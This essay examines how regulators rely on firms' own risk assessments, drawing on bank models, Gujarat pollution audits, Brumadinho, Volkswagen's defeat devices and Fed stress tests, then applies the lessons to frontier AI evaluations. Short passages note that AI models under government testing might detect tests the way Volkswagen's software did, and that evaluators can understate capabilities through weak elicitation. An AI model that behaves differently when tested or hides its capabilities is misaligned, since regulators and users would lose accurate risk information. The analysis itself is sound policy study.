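Careful banks can disagree about a borrower because they have different data or experience, but this does not explain why the errors mostly favoured the banks, especially those short of capital. Ewert and Szczesny asked whether German banks were ready for internal models and found that their rating systems were not comparable. In 2012, Britain's Financial Services Authority also found differences when it compared banks' estimates for the same hypothetical loans.

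A stronger defence is that the flat rule ignores differences between borrowers. Behn and colleagues calculated how much capital the unsecured part of the approved German loans required under the banks' estimates, and how much it would have required under actual default rates. Applying the flat 8 percent to the same loans gives a third figure. All amounts are in billions of euros.

| Bank's estimate of default risk | Flat rule | Bank's estimates | Actual default rates |
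|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 46 | 11 | 35 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Above 1.1% | 12 | 21 | 22 |
| Total | 80 | 46 | 80 |

The flat rule requires almost exactly the total capital that actual defaults justify, while the banks' estimates leave the total about €35 billion short. The flat rule's match is partly by design because regulators calibrated the formula to require only slightly less than the flat rule on average. For the riskiest loans, though, the flat rule requires little more than half of what actual defaults justify, while the banks' estimates are only about 5 percent short. The period included a recession, so its default rates may be higher than the long-run average that the formula is meant to use.

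The banks therefore ranked borrowers fairly well but underestimated the overall level of risk. A regulator could in principle keep the ranking and scale up the estimates to match past defaults. Banks might respond by lowering their estimates further, as the firm does in the advice model, but here the regulator would be able to detect this from the next year's defaults.

Internal models may also have had benefits that these studies do not measure. Banks that adopted them increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to other banks, with larger increases for borrowers with low estimated risk. Behn and colleagues do not say whether the reform did more harm than good.

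### Limits on how far a model can cut capital

Regulators have responded partly by inspecting banks' models more closely. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review of internal models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff. Behn and colleagues doubt that more supervisors would solve the problem, or that models built by supervisors would avoid it, because banks change their behaviour once they know the rule. They think simpler rules with less discretion might work better.

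The Basel Committee moved partly in that direction in December 2017, when it agreed to bar the advanced version for some kinds of borrower and to set a minimum for banks' estimates. In the current text, no company's estimated default probability may be below 0.05 percent. That minimum would have done little about the worst errors in Germany, where the average estimate in the lowest group was already 0.06 percent and the actual default rate was almost nine times as high.

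A more powerful change is the output floor, which limits how far a bank's total requirement can fall below what the standard rules would require. Basel II had a temporary floor based on the 1988 rules. It was due to fall from 95 to 80 percent over the first three years, according to the Bank for International Settlements, which publishes the committee's standards.

If one bank had held all the German loans in the table, a floor at 80 percent of the flat rule would have raised its required capital from €46 billion to at least €64 billion, closing about half the gap with the flat rule. While a floor is binding, a bank can't reduce its required capital by lowering its risk estimates or by lending to safer companies. The original reason for using models was to require less capital for safer loans.

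The committee's standards take effect only when governments or national regulators adopt them. Behn and colleagues wrote in 2021 that major jurisdictions had yet to implement the 2017 changes and that bank lobby groups were resisting them.

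## Field experiments on auditors paid by the firms they check

When a firm chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor may lose the client by reporting bad news and may gain several others by being known as lenient. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists and the pollution regulator tested a different arrangement at randomly chosen plants and sent independent engineers to check whether the auditors' reports were accurate.

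### The old system in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced pollution audits in 1996 because the regulator's own inspections seemed unable to enforce the limits. Under the system described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a plant with high pollution potential had to hire a certified audit firm each year. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler smoke, and sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

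The rules were strict on paper. Each four-person audit team needed relevant degrees and could audit at most 15 plants a year. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. A plant that filed no audit risked closure.

The board, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. The board hardly reviewed them, and industry sued unsuccessfully to end the audits, arguing that the board did nothing with them. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about $480 on average, and some people said a report could cost as little as $200. Taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about $800, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

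### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered all 473 small and medium-sized plants that qualified for these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Most made textiles. The researchers put 233 plants, chosen at random, under a new system for the audit years 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- Assignment: the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
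- Central pay: auditors received a flat fee of about $900 per audit from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Back-checks: engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same place, typically about ten days after the auditor. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
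- Accuracy bonuses: in the second year only, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Under the new system, a few back-checks determined an auditor's fee for every audit, so the researchers could meet the condition for random checks to deter false reports without repeating most of the auditors' work.

Near the end of the second year, engineers also made unannounced back-checks at plants under the old system. The board never saw these results, and they did not affect anyone's pay. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups.

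### Readings just below the limit

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot in boiler smoke. The back-checks found 59 percent of plants above it. Auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously between 75 and 100 percent of the limit:

| Plants | Auditors' readings in this range | Back-check readings in this range |
|---|---|---|
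| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Clustering alone would not prove that auditors made up their numbers, because it could also occur if plants cleaned their smoke just enough to comply, or if the government had set the limit at a level most plants could barely meet. In either case, the back-checks would also have clustered just under the limit, but they were widely spread and even included more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who wants to avoid the cost of measuring can write down a figure slightly under the limit, however much the plant pollutes.

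Across all pollutants, 56 percent of back-check readings at plants under the old system were within the limits, but auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. The new system cut this gap to about 5 points, so false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Some false reports remained, as the table shows for particulate matter.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system than at one under the old system, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

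### What the plants did

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all the reduction was in wastewater, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They believe those readings were genuine, however, because the plants had a history of violations.

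The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. These plants had the most to fear from an honest audit, because the board was much more likely to punish them. When its inspectors found a plant at up to 1.5 times a limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 percent of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 percent. If the board had never punished anyone, the same audits might have been more accurate without making the air or water any cleaner.

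Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. Their estimate of cleanup costs includes equipment but not the expense of running it.

### Why nobody can say which part worked

Every plant in the new system got all four parts of it, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Testing every combination would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants, too few plants in each for useful estimates.

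The researchers also doubted that the parts would have much effect on their own. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep a higher fee or share it with the plant. Without random assignment, plants could keep looking for a lenient auditor, and an auditor would still profit from being known as one. And if the fee did not cover the cost of the measurements, even a randomly assigned auditor would be tempted to invent them.

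There is weaker evidence that the bonus money made auditors more accurate. Just when the bonuses started, reported pollution at new-system plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. However, the researchers had explained the bonus formula by applying it to each auditor's first-year readings, so some auditors may have improved because they had learned how their readings compared with the engineers'.

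The back-checks may also have improved accuracy on their own. In the final season, auditors who had recently had a back-check at an old-system plant became more accurate at such plants, perhaps because they realized that engineers might visit those plants too.

Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. Doing the work properly cost an auditor roughly $520 more than skipping it, while the average fee rose by about $420. An honest auditor under the new system could therefore earn slightly less than a dishonest auditor under the old one.

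The experiment lasted only two years. Over a longer period, auditors might have made friends with the engineers who checked them, or plants might have found other ways to influence the results.

### More inspections, but little more compliance

The same team also tested a simpler remedy at the same time, sending the board's own inspectors more often. This experiment involved 960 plants, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that ran it. For their paper of the same title, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate for some of the plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random. These plants were more than twice as likely as the others to receive an inspection and a citation for breaking the limits, according to an earlier version of the paper, but compliance rose only slightly.

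The researchers blame poor targeting. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, but might make ten visits to those it expected to be dirtiest. The random visits were less likely to reach the extreme polluters that the board was willing to punish severely. Duflo and colleagues fitted a model to the experiment and estimate that inspections the board targeted reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. This estimate comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the finding about compliance.

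Random back-checks did much more than random inspections because auditors knew that a back-check could affect the fee for all their work. An extra inspection tests only one plant, which is probably not dirty enough for the board to shut down. The inspectors' discretion was also valuable, even though the researchers found that the board knew little about how much each plant polluted. Better audits could help the board decide where to send inspectors.

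### Credit ratings before and after issuers paid

A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and many regulators rely on ratings. American rating agencies once charged the investors who used their ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. This gave researchers a four-year period when the two agencies were paid differently for rating the same bonds.

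Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used Moody's ratings as a benchmark for S&P's. While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Ratings rose only for bonds that S&P could expect to bring higher fees or that had lower credit quality, where the temptation to please the issuer was greatest.

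A higher rating may also be a more accurate one. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same change and finds that agencies paid by issuers became better and quicker at predicting default, relative to those paid by investors. If so, S&P had been too pessimistic, and its later ratings contained more information. An agency may learn most from closer contact when a company is weak, which could explain part of the pattern that Jiang and colleagues found. It is harder to see why greater accuracy would raise ratings more for bonds with higher expected fees.

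Charging investors again would not guarantee neutral ratings, because an investor who owns a bond would like a good rating and one who is betting against it would like a bad one. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) offers preliminary evidence that investor-paid ratings lean towards the clients' positions, though less so when the rated company has more sophisticated investors. The central fund in Gujarat avoided this problem because it had no stake in what the auditors found.

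### Who pays factory auditors, and who they are

Clothing brands and other large buyers often require their suppliers to pass audits of working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did.

Payment was only one of several influences on what auditors reported. Short and colleagues also found that audit teams reported fewer violations if they had visited the supplier before, had less training or experience, or were all men. Changing who pays would leave these differences in place. A regulator can require training or rotate teams without setting up a fund, but Gujarat's old system already limited repeat visits and set rules about qualifications, and its auditors still misreported.

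This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned the auditors at random or returned to count the violations. Buyers might pay for audits mainly at factories they already worry about. The report from a second visit might also be correct in listing fewer violations, because the factory's managers had fixed those from the first.

Suppliers sometimes improve after an audit. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found larger improvements when auditors were highly trained or the monitoring programme was cooperative in tone, and especially when both were true. Suppliers also improved more when they were at greater risk of exposure and their buyers were sensitive to that exposure. As in Gujarat, audits seem to have had more effect where somebody would act on a bad result.

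### The dam at Brumadinho

On January 25, 2019, a dam at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed and released about 12 million cubic metres of mining waste. The dam was 86 metres high and belonged to the mining company Vale. The waste buried workers and residents, and Brazilian authorities count 272 deaths, including two unborn children.

Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had declared the dam stable. Mine owners in Brazil must give the National Mining Agency such a declaration from a specialist auditor twice a year, and must stop operations at any dam without one, according to Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026). TÜV SÜD was working for Vale, so refusing to declare the dam stable would have had serious consequences for its client.

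Prosecutors in the state of Minas Gerais say the declaration was false. They cite internal emails from May 2018 as evidence that TÜV SÜD staff knew the dam was unstable and gave in to pressure from Vale. Estado de Minas' *Caso Brumadinho* (2026) reports that, according to victims' lawyers, employees worried in these emails about losing contracts with Vale if they refused to certify. The prosecutors add that other certifiers had already identified risks at the dam. If they are right, Vale's freedom to choose its certifier may have mattered as much as the fee.

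TÜV SÜD denies responsibility. It told TNOnline (*Tribunal de Munique realiza audiências em processo contra TÜV SÜD*) that the dam was stable when its subsidiary issued the declarations, that the declarations complied with the law, and that an official inspection in November 2018 found no safety problems. It also says nobody has conclusively shown that the certification caused the collapse. The inspection partly supports its position, but officials can miss a weakness inside a dam, and they may have looked less carefully because they had a certificate.

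No court had settled these questions by early December 2026. In Munich, 1,456 relatives and survivors and two municipalities are suing TÜV SÜD for more than €600 million in a civil case decided under Brazilian law. The court heard an expert on that law in May and began questioning engineers on December 2, with further sessions set for December 3 and 10. One issue is whether a German engineer had enough data to judge the dam's stability. A lawyer for the claimants says Brazilian staff presented their concerns to the engineer before the decision to certify. The first witness, a Brazilian engineer, testified that he had not discussed technical matters with his German colleague, according to dpa-AFX's *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien*. More hearings should follow in the first half of 2027, and nobody expects a ruling before then.

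The criminal cases are also unfinished. A federal court in Belo Horizonte began hearings against Vale, TÜV SÜD and former executives in February 2026 and has scheduled 76 sessions up to May 2027 (Diario de Pernambuco, *Justiça inicia audiências sobre rompimento de barragem em Brumadinho*, 2026). Vale's former president became a defendant again in June, on charges of aggravated homicide and environmental crimes, according to Estado de Minas' *Ex-presidente da Vale volta a ser réu em ações pelo desastre* (2026). Munich prosecutors have been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager for negligent homicide since 2019 but have not decided whether to charge him. The time limit for prosecution expires in January 2029, according to *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a statement by ECCHR, a human rights group that supported the complaint against him.

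### When nobody can take a second reading

The Gujarat reform relied on engineers who could return to a chimney within a couple of weeks and measure the same pollutant. Nobody can measure a dam's chance of collapsing, so a certifier has to estimate it from samples, drawings and calculations.

Random assignment and central pay are still possible in such cases, and they would remove the fear of losing a client that TÜV SÜD's employees allegedly felt. Supporters of a central fund for AI evaluators hope for the same benefit. But the experiment provides no evidence on how well assignment and pay work without back-checks, and auditors on a flat fee earn the same whether or not their reports are careful.

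A regulator's inspectors could still confirm that the certifier visited the site, took the samples and copied the instrument readings correctly. These checks would catch invented data, which was much of the problem in Gujarat, but not an engineer who samples correctly and then makes a generous assumption about how the material behaves when wet.

The regulator could pay a second team to repeat the analysis. If the teams disagreed, the regulator would know that the answer was uncertain but not which team was right. Even if they agreed, both might have used the same faulty method, as Japanese engineers did for tsunami heights.

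Accuracy bonuses are the hardest part of the Gujarat experiment to copy. Auditors there could earn them by measuring carefully, because the engineers were measuring the same thing. If a certifier's bonus depended on matching another expert's opinion, the safest strategy would be to predict that opinion and leave out any unusual worry, because the first certifier to notice a new hazard would earn less for reporting it.

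A regulator could also plant a problem and see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Rahman (2012) on this idea. For example, the regulator could slip a known error into the data it gives a certifier. This would test how carefully the certifier looks, but only for the kinds of error the regulator can imagine.

Officials could also look for clustering across many reports. If hundreds of dams had safety margins just above the legal minimum, some certifiers might be adjusting their calculations so that dams pass. But engineers also design dams close to the minimum to save money, and ruling out this kind of innocent explanation in Gujarat required back-checks. Clustering would be a good reason to examine those dams first.

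Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors to choose from. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, but only a handful of firms may be able to assess a complicated dam, and each would need time to learn it. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. Longer assignments may lead auditors to report fewer violations, however, as teams that returned to the same supplier did in the factory audits.

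## Regulators that measure or model for themselves

A regulator can produce the estimate itself instead of trying to improve the auditors that firms hire. It can measure the hazard, build its own model or rerun the firm's analysis from the raw data. All of these make it less dependent on the firm, but the firm often still supplies part of the estimate, and any error in that part carries through to the result.

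### Methane from the air

EPA publishes a yearly estimate of the methane that escapes from the oil and gas industry. Much of it comes from a simple multiplication:

emissions = number of wells, valves, compressors and so on × average leak from each

The model is the government's own, but it calculates the total rather than measuring it. Companies report many of the counts it uses, and the averages come from measurements at a limited number of sites.

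*Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues, 2018) estimated that the industry released 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, give or take 2 million, about 60 percent more than EPA's figure. That is 2.3 percent of the gas produced, compared with EPA's 1.4 percent, according to the University of Michigan's *Oil, gas methane emissions 60 percent higher than EPA reports* (2018). The researchers measured whole facilities from the ground and checked the results with aircraft.

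Sherwin and colleagues published a larger survey in *Nature* in 2024, with 986,238 aerial measurements from six producing regions. They estimated an average loss of 2.95 percent, almost three times EPA's 1.01 percent (New England News Collaborative, 2024). These are the original figures; the team has since released *Data and code for correction to 'US oil and gas system emissions'*. The gap also varied a lot by place, and in the surveyed parts of Pennsylvania and Colorado the team's estimates were about the same as EPA's or lower, according to Technology Networks' *Methane emissions from US fossil fuel facilities are nearly three times higher*.

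Averages from small samples are unreliable here because a few sites leak far more than the rest. Axios' *Methane emissions are triple government estimates* (2024) reports that between 0.05 and 1.66 percent of well sites produced most of the well-site emissions. Suppose the share is 1 percent. A crew that measures 50 sites at random then has about a 60 percent chance of missing all the big leaks, in which case its average will be far too low. Alvarez and colleagues think the usual methods also miss methane that escapes when equipment is not working normally. Sampling and method errors could therefore explain much of this gap without any company hiding anything.

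MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production*, found an even larger gap. They flew over areas that accounted for 70 percent of onshore production in 2023 and measured about five times as much methane from oil and gas as the EPA estimates for the same areas. Most of them work for the Environmental Defense Fund, which campaigns for lower emissions, but their results broadly agreed with other teams' measurements.

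The factor of five applies only to the surveyed areas. EPA attributes 79 percent of onshore emissions to the unsurveyed areas, which produce only 30 percent of the oil and gas, so its averages may be too low in some regions and too high in others. The national total is about 1.8 times EPA's estimate if EPA is right about the unsurveyed areas, and about 1.5 times if those areas leak at the same rate as the surveyed ones. These ratios are rough because each flight lasted only about two hours, in daytime, and the team compared the results with EPA figures for 2020.

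Canada has started to use atmospheric measurements in its official emissions inventory. MacKay and colleagues say this has greatly narrowed the gap between the country's reported and measured emissions.

### Diesel cars on the road

Carmakers used to prove that a diesel car met nitrogen oxide limits by running it on rollers in a laboratory at a fixed pattern of speeds. In 2014, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, published road measurements of 15 modern diesel cars. On average, the cars emitted about seven times the European limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre.

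Engineers at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars on American roads under an ICCT contract worth about $50,000. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW X5 mostly met the limit, so the other two cars' high readings were hard to blame on the equipment or on road testing itself. California regulators and EPA questioned Volkswagen for more than a year and withheld approval of its 2016 diesels. In September 2015, the company admitted that its software detected laboratory tests and fully turned on the emission controls only during them. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

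EPA tested some cars in its own laboratory, but independent testing was little help while the manufacturer knew exactly what the test looked like (governments that test AI models have to worry about this too). A road test is harder to recognize because the route, traffic and weather vary.

Fraud explains only part of the European gap. The laboratory cycle was gentle, and manufacturers argued that the rules let them reduce emission controls to protect the engine. European officials were also slow to act on their own measurements. The European Commission's research centre had found excess emissions on the road by 2011, but the EU did not make road tests binding for new models until 2017, and it initially let cars emit 2.1 times the limit.

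### Automatic air monitors in China

Chinese cities used to collect their own air pollution readings and send them to the central government, which could not check them. City leaders' promotions depended partly on these readings, so they had an incentive to report low numbers, as polluting companies do.

From 2012, China's central government connected monitoring stations to a network that sent readings directly to Beijing every hour. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared reports from just before and just after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10, a measure of airborne particles, jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre. That is 35 percent of the average after the switch, and roughly half of what the cities had been reporting before it.

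The equipment for measuring PM10 had not changed, and satellite readings showed no jump on those dates. The most likely explanation is that cities had left out their worst hours and days or reported false numbers. But underreporting was far from universal. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) notes statistically significant increases in 33 of the 74 cities for which the researchers could make separate estimates. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to underreport more.

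| Hazard | Compared with | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| US oil and gas methane, 2015 | EPA's inventory | 1.6 times |
| Methane in six US regions | EPA's inventory | about 3 times, as first published |
| Methane in areas with 70% of US onshore production | EPA's figure for the same areas | about 5 times |
| Modern diesel cars on the road | The European limit | about 7 times |
| Volkswagen Jetta on the road | The US limit | 15 to 35 times |
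| Particles in Chinese cities | Earlier manual reports | about 1.5 times |

Automation did not end the problem, because somebody still had to look after the stations. Local officials found other tricks, such as spraying water near the sensors. In 2016, the central government hired six companies to run the nearly 1,500 stations because it lacked the staff to do so itself. As in the Gujarat experiment, the monitored party neither chose nor paid its monitor.

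Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities got around the reform by giving other business to the companies that ran their pollution monitors. After the reform, the chance that a city had awarded a contract to the company running its monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent. Cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion accounted for the increase. Once a city signed such a contract, its stations reported less pollution, but satellite readings did not change. Cities also punished fewer polluters near the stations.

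The researchers estimate that collusion cancelled 65 to 130 percent of the reform's benefit in cities that signed these contracts. The estimate is rough and comes from a working paper, and cities chose when to sign. But it suggests that randomly assigning auditors and paying them centrally may not be enough in Gujarat either, if a plant can hire its auditor for other work.

### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

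A regulator cannot measure a bank's future losses, so it needs a model. German supervisors approved models that the banks had built. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, instead runs its own models of how large banks would fare in a severe recession.

In the 2026 scenario, US unemployment rises to 10 percent, house prices fall by about 30 percent and commercial property prices by 39 percent. The Fed applies this scenario to 32 banks, projects each one's losses and income, and sets a capital requirement from the result:

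stress capital buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

All the terms are percentages of the bank's risk-weighted assets, and the buffer must be at least 2.5 percent. If a bank's capital falls from 12 percent to 9 percent in the scenario and it plans dividends worth 0.5 percent, its buffer is 3.5 percent, which it must hold on top of the ordinary minimum. A bank cannot lower the buffer by giving its borrowers better ratings in its own model, though the Fed still depends on the banks for data about their loans.

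Bank trade groups sued in 2024, complaining that the Federal Reserve's models were opaque and made capital requirements volatile, according to Hintze (2026). In October 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for comments on its models and scenarios. It proposed to publish the equations, variables and assumptions, and to consult the public before any material change, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

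Publishing the Fed's model could help banks adapt to its errors. Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 6 percent in a recession, but the model predicts 8 percent for one and 4 percent for the other. The errors cancel for a bank that holds equal amounts of both. A bank that knows the equations can move all its money into the second kind. The model then predicts a loss of 4 percent instead of 6, and the bank holds too little capital even though it has reported everything truthfully. If many banks did this, they would also all hold the same kind of loan, whose losses the model underestimates.

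Keeping the model secret also prevents outsiders from finding the Fed's mistakes, and a mistake may force a bank to raise capital. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said public comments would let it "correct any deficiencies in our supervisory models". In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) decided to leave each bank's buffer unchanged until 2027 so that it could use the revised models. The requirements will therefore rest on older results for longer.

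The Federal Reserve (2026) adopted the final rules on September 30 by six votes to one, according to Campbell's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). The Fed must now consult the public every year, and from 2028 it will also average each bank's last two results. It expects the changes to halve the year-to-year swings in capital requirements without much effect on the total. Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, voted against the rules. He argued that the stress test would lose credibility and no longer be an effective way to assess the largest banks' capital, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*.

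Banks have had no time to respond to the new rules, so nobody knows yet how much they will adapt. The German banks' default estimates fell when a known formula rewarded low estimates, which gives Barr's worry some support. A sensible compromise would be to publish the models but keep some of each year's scenarios secret until banks have reported their portfolios. That would help less if the same loans looked too safe in every scenario.

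### When the regulator's model is the problem

The US government had already tried a public stress test on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that backed much of the American mortgage market. In 1992, Congress told their regulator to build a test specific enough for outsiders to run, and the regulator took until 2001 to finish the rule for it. Both companies kept passing until shortly before the government had to take them over in September 2008.

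Frame, Gerardi and Willen, economists at two of the Fed's regional banks, examined that test in 2015. They found that the regulator had never re-estimated the model as the mortgage market changed, and that its house-price scenario was too mild. Their findings are a reason to worry about slow public rulemaking, but secrecy would not have fixed either problem.

The Fed's tests can also miss a hazard. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. It was not yet subject to the Fed's test, but the test might not have caught the problem, because the Fed's main scenario for 2022 assumed that rates would fall. A single official scenario focuses everyone on the same danger, whereas a bank's own analysts might notice an unusual one. EPA's methane inventory and the Minerals Management Service's spill estimate for the Gulf were also government figures,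 and both were far too low.

### Raw data from drug trials

A drug company usually designs, pays for and runs the trials of its own product. The FDA then asks for the data on each patient, and its statisticians repeat the company's main calculations and run others. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has traditionally worked from the company's reports and summary tables, and asked the company for extra analyses when it had doubts. In September 2022, the EMA began a pilot to collect and analyse patient data itself for about ten applications.

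A regulator that independently reviews complete data can reach very different conclusions from those companies publish. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with journal articles. The FDA had judged 51 percent of the trials positive, while 94 percent of the published trials appeared positive. Much of this gap came from unpublished trials and articles that emphasized an outcome other than the one planned. So the FDA benefited from seeing every trial and its original plan, as well as the raw data.

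It is less clear whether reanalysis changes many approvals. A comparison by FDA and EMA staff of 107 applications from 2014 to 2016 found that the agencies' final decisions agreed in 98 percent of cases. Reanalysis may still have affected the warnings or the approved doses. The EMA may also benefit from the FDA's work, because companies that send the same trials to both agencies know that American statisticians will check the data. If so, Europe's experience is a poor guide to what would happen if nobody checked the data.

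The FDA's leaders also do not always follow the agency's own analysis. In 2021, the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab even though its statistical reviewer thought the evidence of benefit was inadequate. Later that year, the EMA's committee recommended refusing approval.

Reviewers can be wrong as well. In 2010, an FDA reviewer went through patient files from a trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone and concluded that the company had handled heart problems in ways that favoured the drug. The FDA restricted the drug's use that year, partly because of other studies. It also ordered an outside reassessment of the trial, which supported the original result, and it lifted most of the restrictions in 2013. Access to the data made it possible to settle the dispute, but that took three years.

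### Cost, time and expertise

| Work | Cost or staff | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Road tests of three diesel cars | about $50,000 | a little over a year |
| China's automated air monitoring network | more than 2 billion yuan expected | about three years |
| First US bank stress test, 2009 | more than 150 officials, for 19 banks | about ten weeks |
| FDA review of a new drug | company's fee of $4.3 million in fiscal 2025 | target of about a year |

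These figures are only loosely comparable because they measure different things. The Chinese total includes the cost of measuring pollutants that the old stations did not cover, and the FDA's fee is not the exact cost of one review. But the diesel tests cost little for what they uncovered, because the engineers needed only a few cars and had a clear legal limit to compare the results with. Permanent monitoring costs much more, as does building a new instrument, which may also fail. The Environmental Defense Fund's methane satellite cost about $88 million and stopped working after 15 months in orbit.

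Independent analysis need not be slower than reading the company's version. Downing and colleagues found in 2012 that the FDA's first review of a new drug took a median of 303 days, against 366 at EMA. The FDA also had fee income and deadlines, so its speed shows only that a review can include reanalysis and still be quick. A well-funded review is not necessarily independent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licence renewal reviews cost nearly as much as the FDA's fee, but staff still copied much of the text of those reviews from the applications.

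Measuring and modeling also require different skills. An agency needs good engineers with portable equipment to measure exhaust, but a bank model needs economists who can maintain it for years and explain it in court. An agency could reasonably measure what it can measure cheaply and leave the rest to firms, as long as it keeps track of which figures it has never checked.

### Plants that wrote their own prevention plans

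Leaving the analysis with firms has also worked in some cases. Fourteen US states required manufacturing plants to study their use of toxic chemicals and write plans for reducing it. Most of these states did not require the plants to carry out their plans. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) compared plants in these states with plants elsewhere. Toxic releases fell by almost 30 percent more at plants that had to plan, and these plants were more likely to change their processes to prevent pollution.

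Coglianese and Lazer's argument for required planning predicts this result. Managers who have to trace where a chemical goes may find that they are wasting something they paid for, and no outside inspector knows the plant well enough to find all of these savings. Reducing the waste then benefits both the firm and the public. An oil company has much less to gain from discovering that it cannot clean up a huge spill, so the result does not easily apply to spill plans.

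The benefit seemed to fade about six years after a state adopted its rule, perhaps because plants had already made the easy improvements. States that required planning may also have differed from the others in ways that a comparison cannot fully adjust for.

The release figures in Bennear's study also came from the plants, which reported them to a federal register. A plant can stop reporting a chemical once it uses less than a threshold amount, and its releases then disappear from the data even if they continue. Bennear later estimated that this could account for as much as 40 percent of the apparent decline in releases in Massachusetts, one of the states with a planning law. Air or water measurements near a sample of the plants would have been a better test of whether the plans worked.

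## How AI rules rely on developers' own risk assessments

Like oil companies before 2010, frontier AI developers write plans for accidents that nobody has much practice handling. They also run most of the tests that determine when those plans apply. The European Union and three American states require some of this work, but none requires a regulator to approve the plan or the test results before a company releases a model.

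### From a threshold to a system card

A developer's safety framework sets out which dangers the company will look for, how serious each must be before it adds safeguards, and who is responsible. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote a template called *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), based mainly on the EU's code of practice and partly on California law. An earlier outline, which METR published in August 2025, starts with identifying and analysing risks and deciding whether they are acceptable, then covers safeguards, monitoring and outside assessors.

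When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card that describes the model and gives test results. A risk report is a longer argument about how much danger remains with safeguards in place, and it may cover models that only the company's own staff use.

A framework might commit the developer to stronger safeguards once a model could give real help to an amateur who wants to make a biological weapon. The developer's staff design a test for this, perhaps a set of laboratory questions, and choose the score that counts as real help. They also decide how much effort to put into getting the model's best performance, run the test and interpret the score. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal safety group then makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide.

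A developer's risk assessment is much like a bank's internal model, because the firm's own estimate determines how much protection it has to pay for. A low risk score lets the developer release its AI model sooner and with fewer restrictions. Staff can get a low score without writing anything false if they make less effort to draw out what the AI model can do. Economists could count defaults to show that the German banks' estimates were too low, but a year without a biological attack is very weak evidence that an AI developer's test was right.

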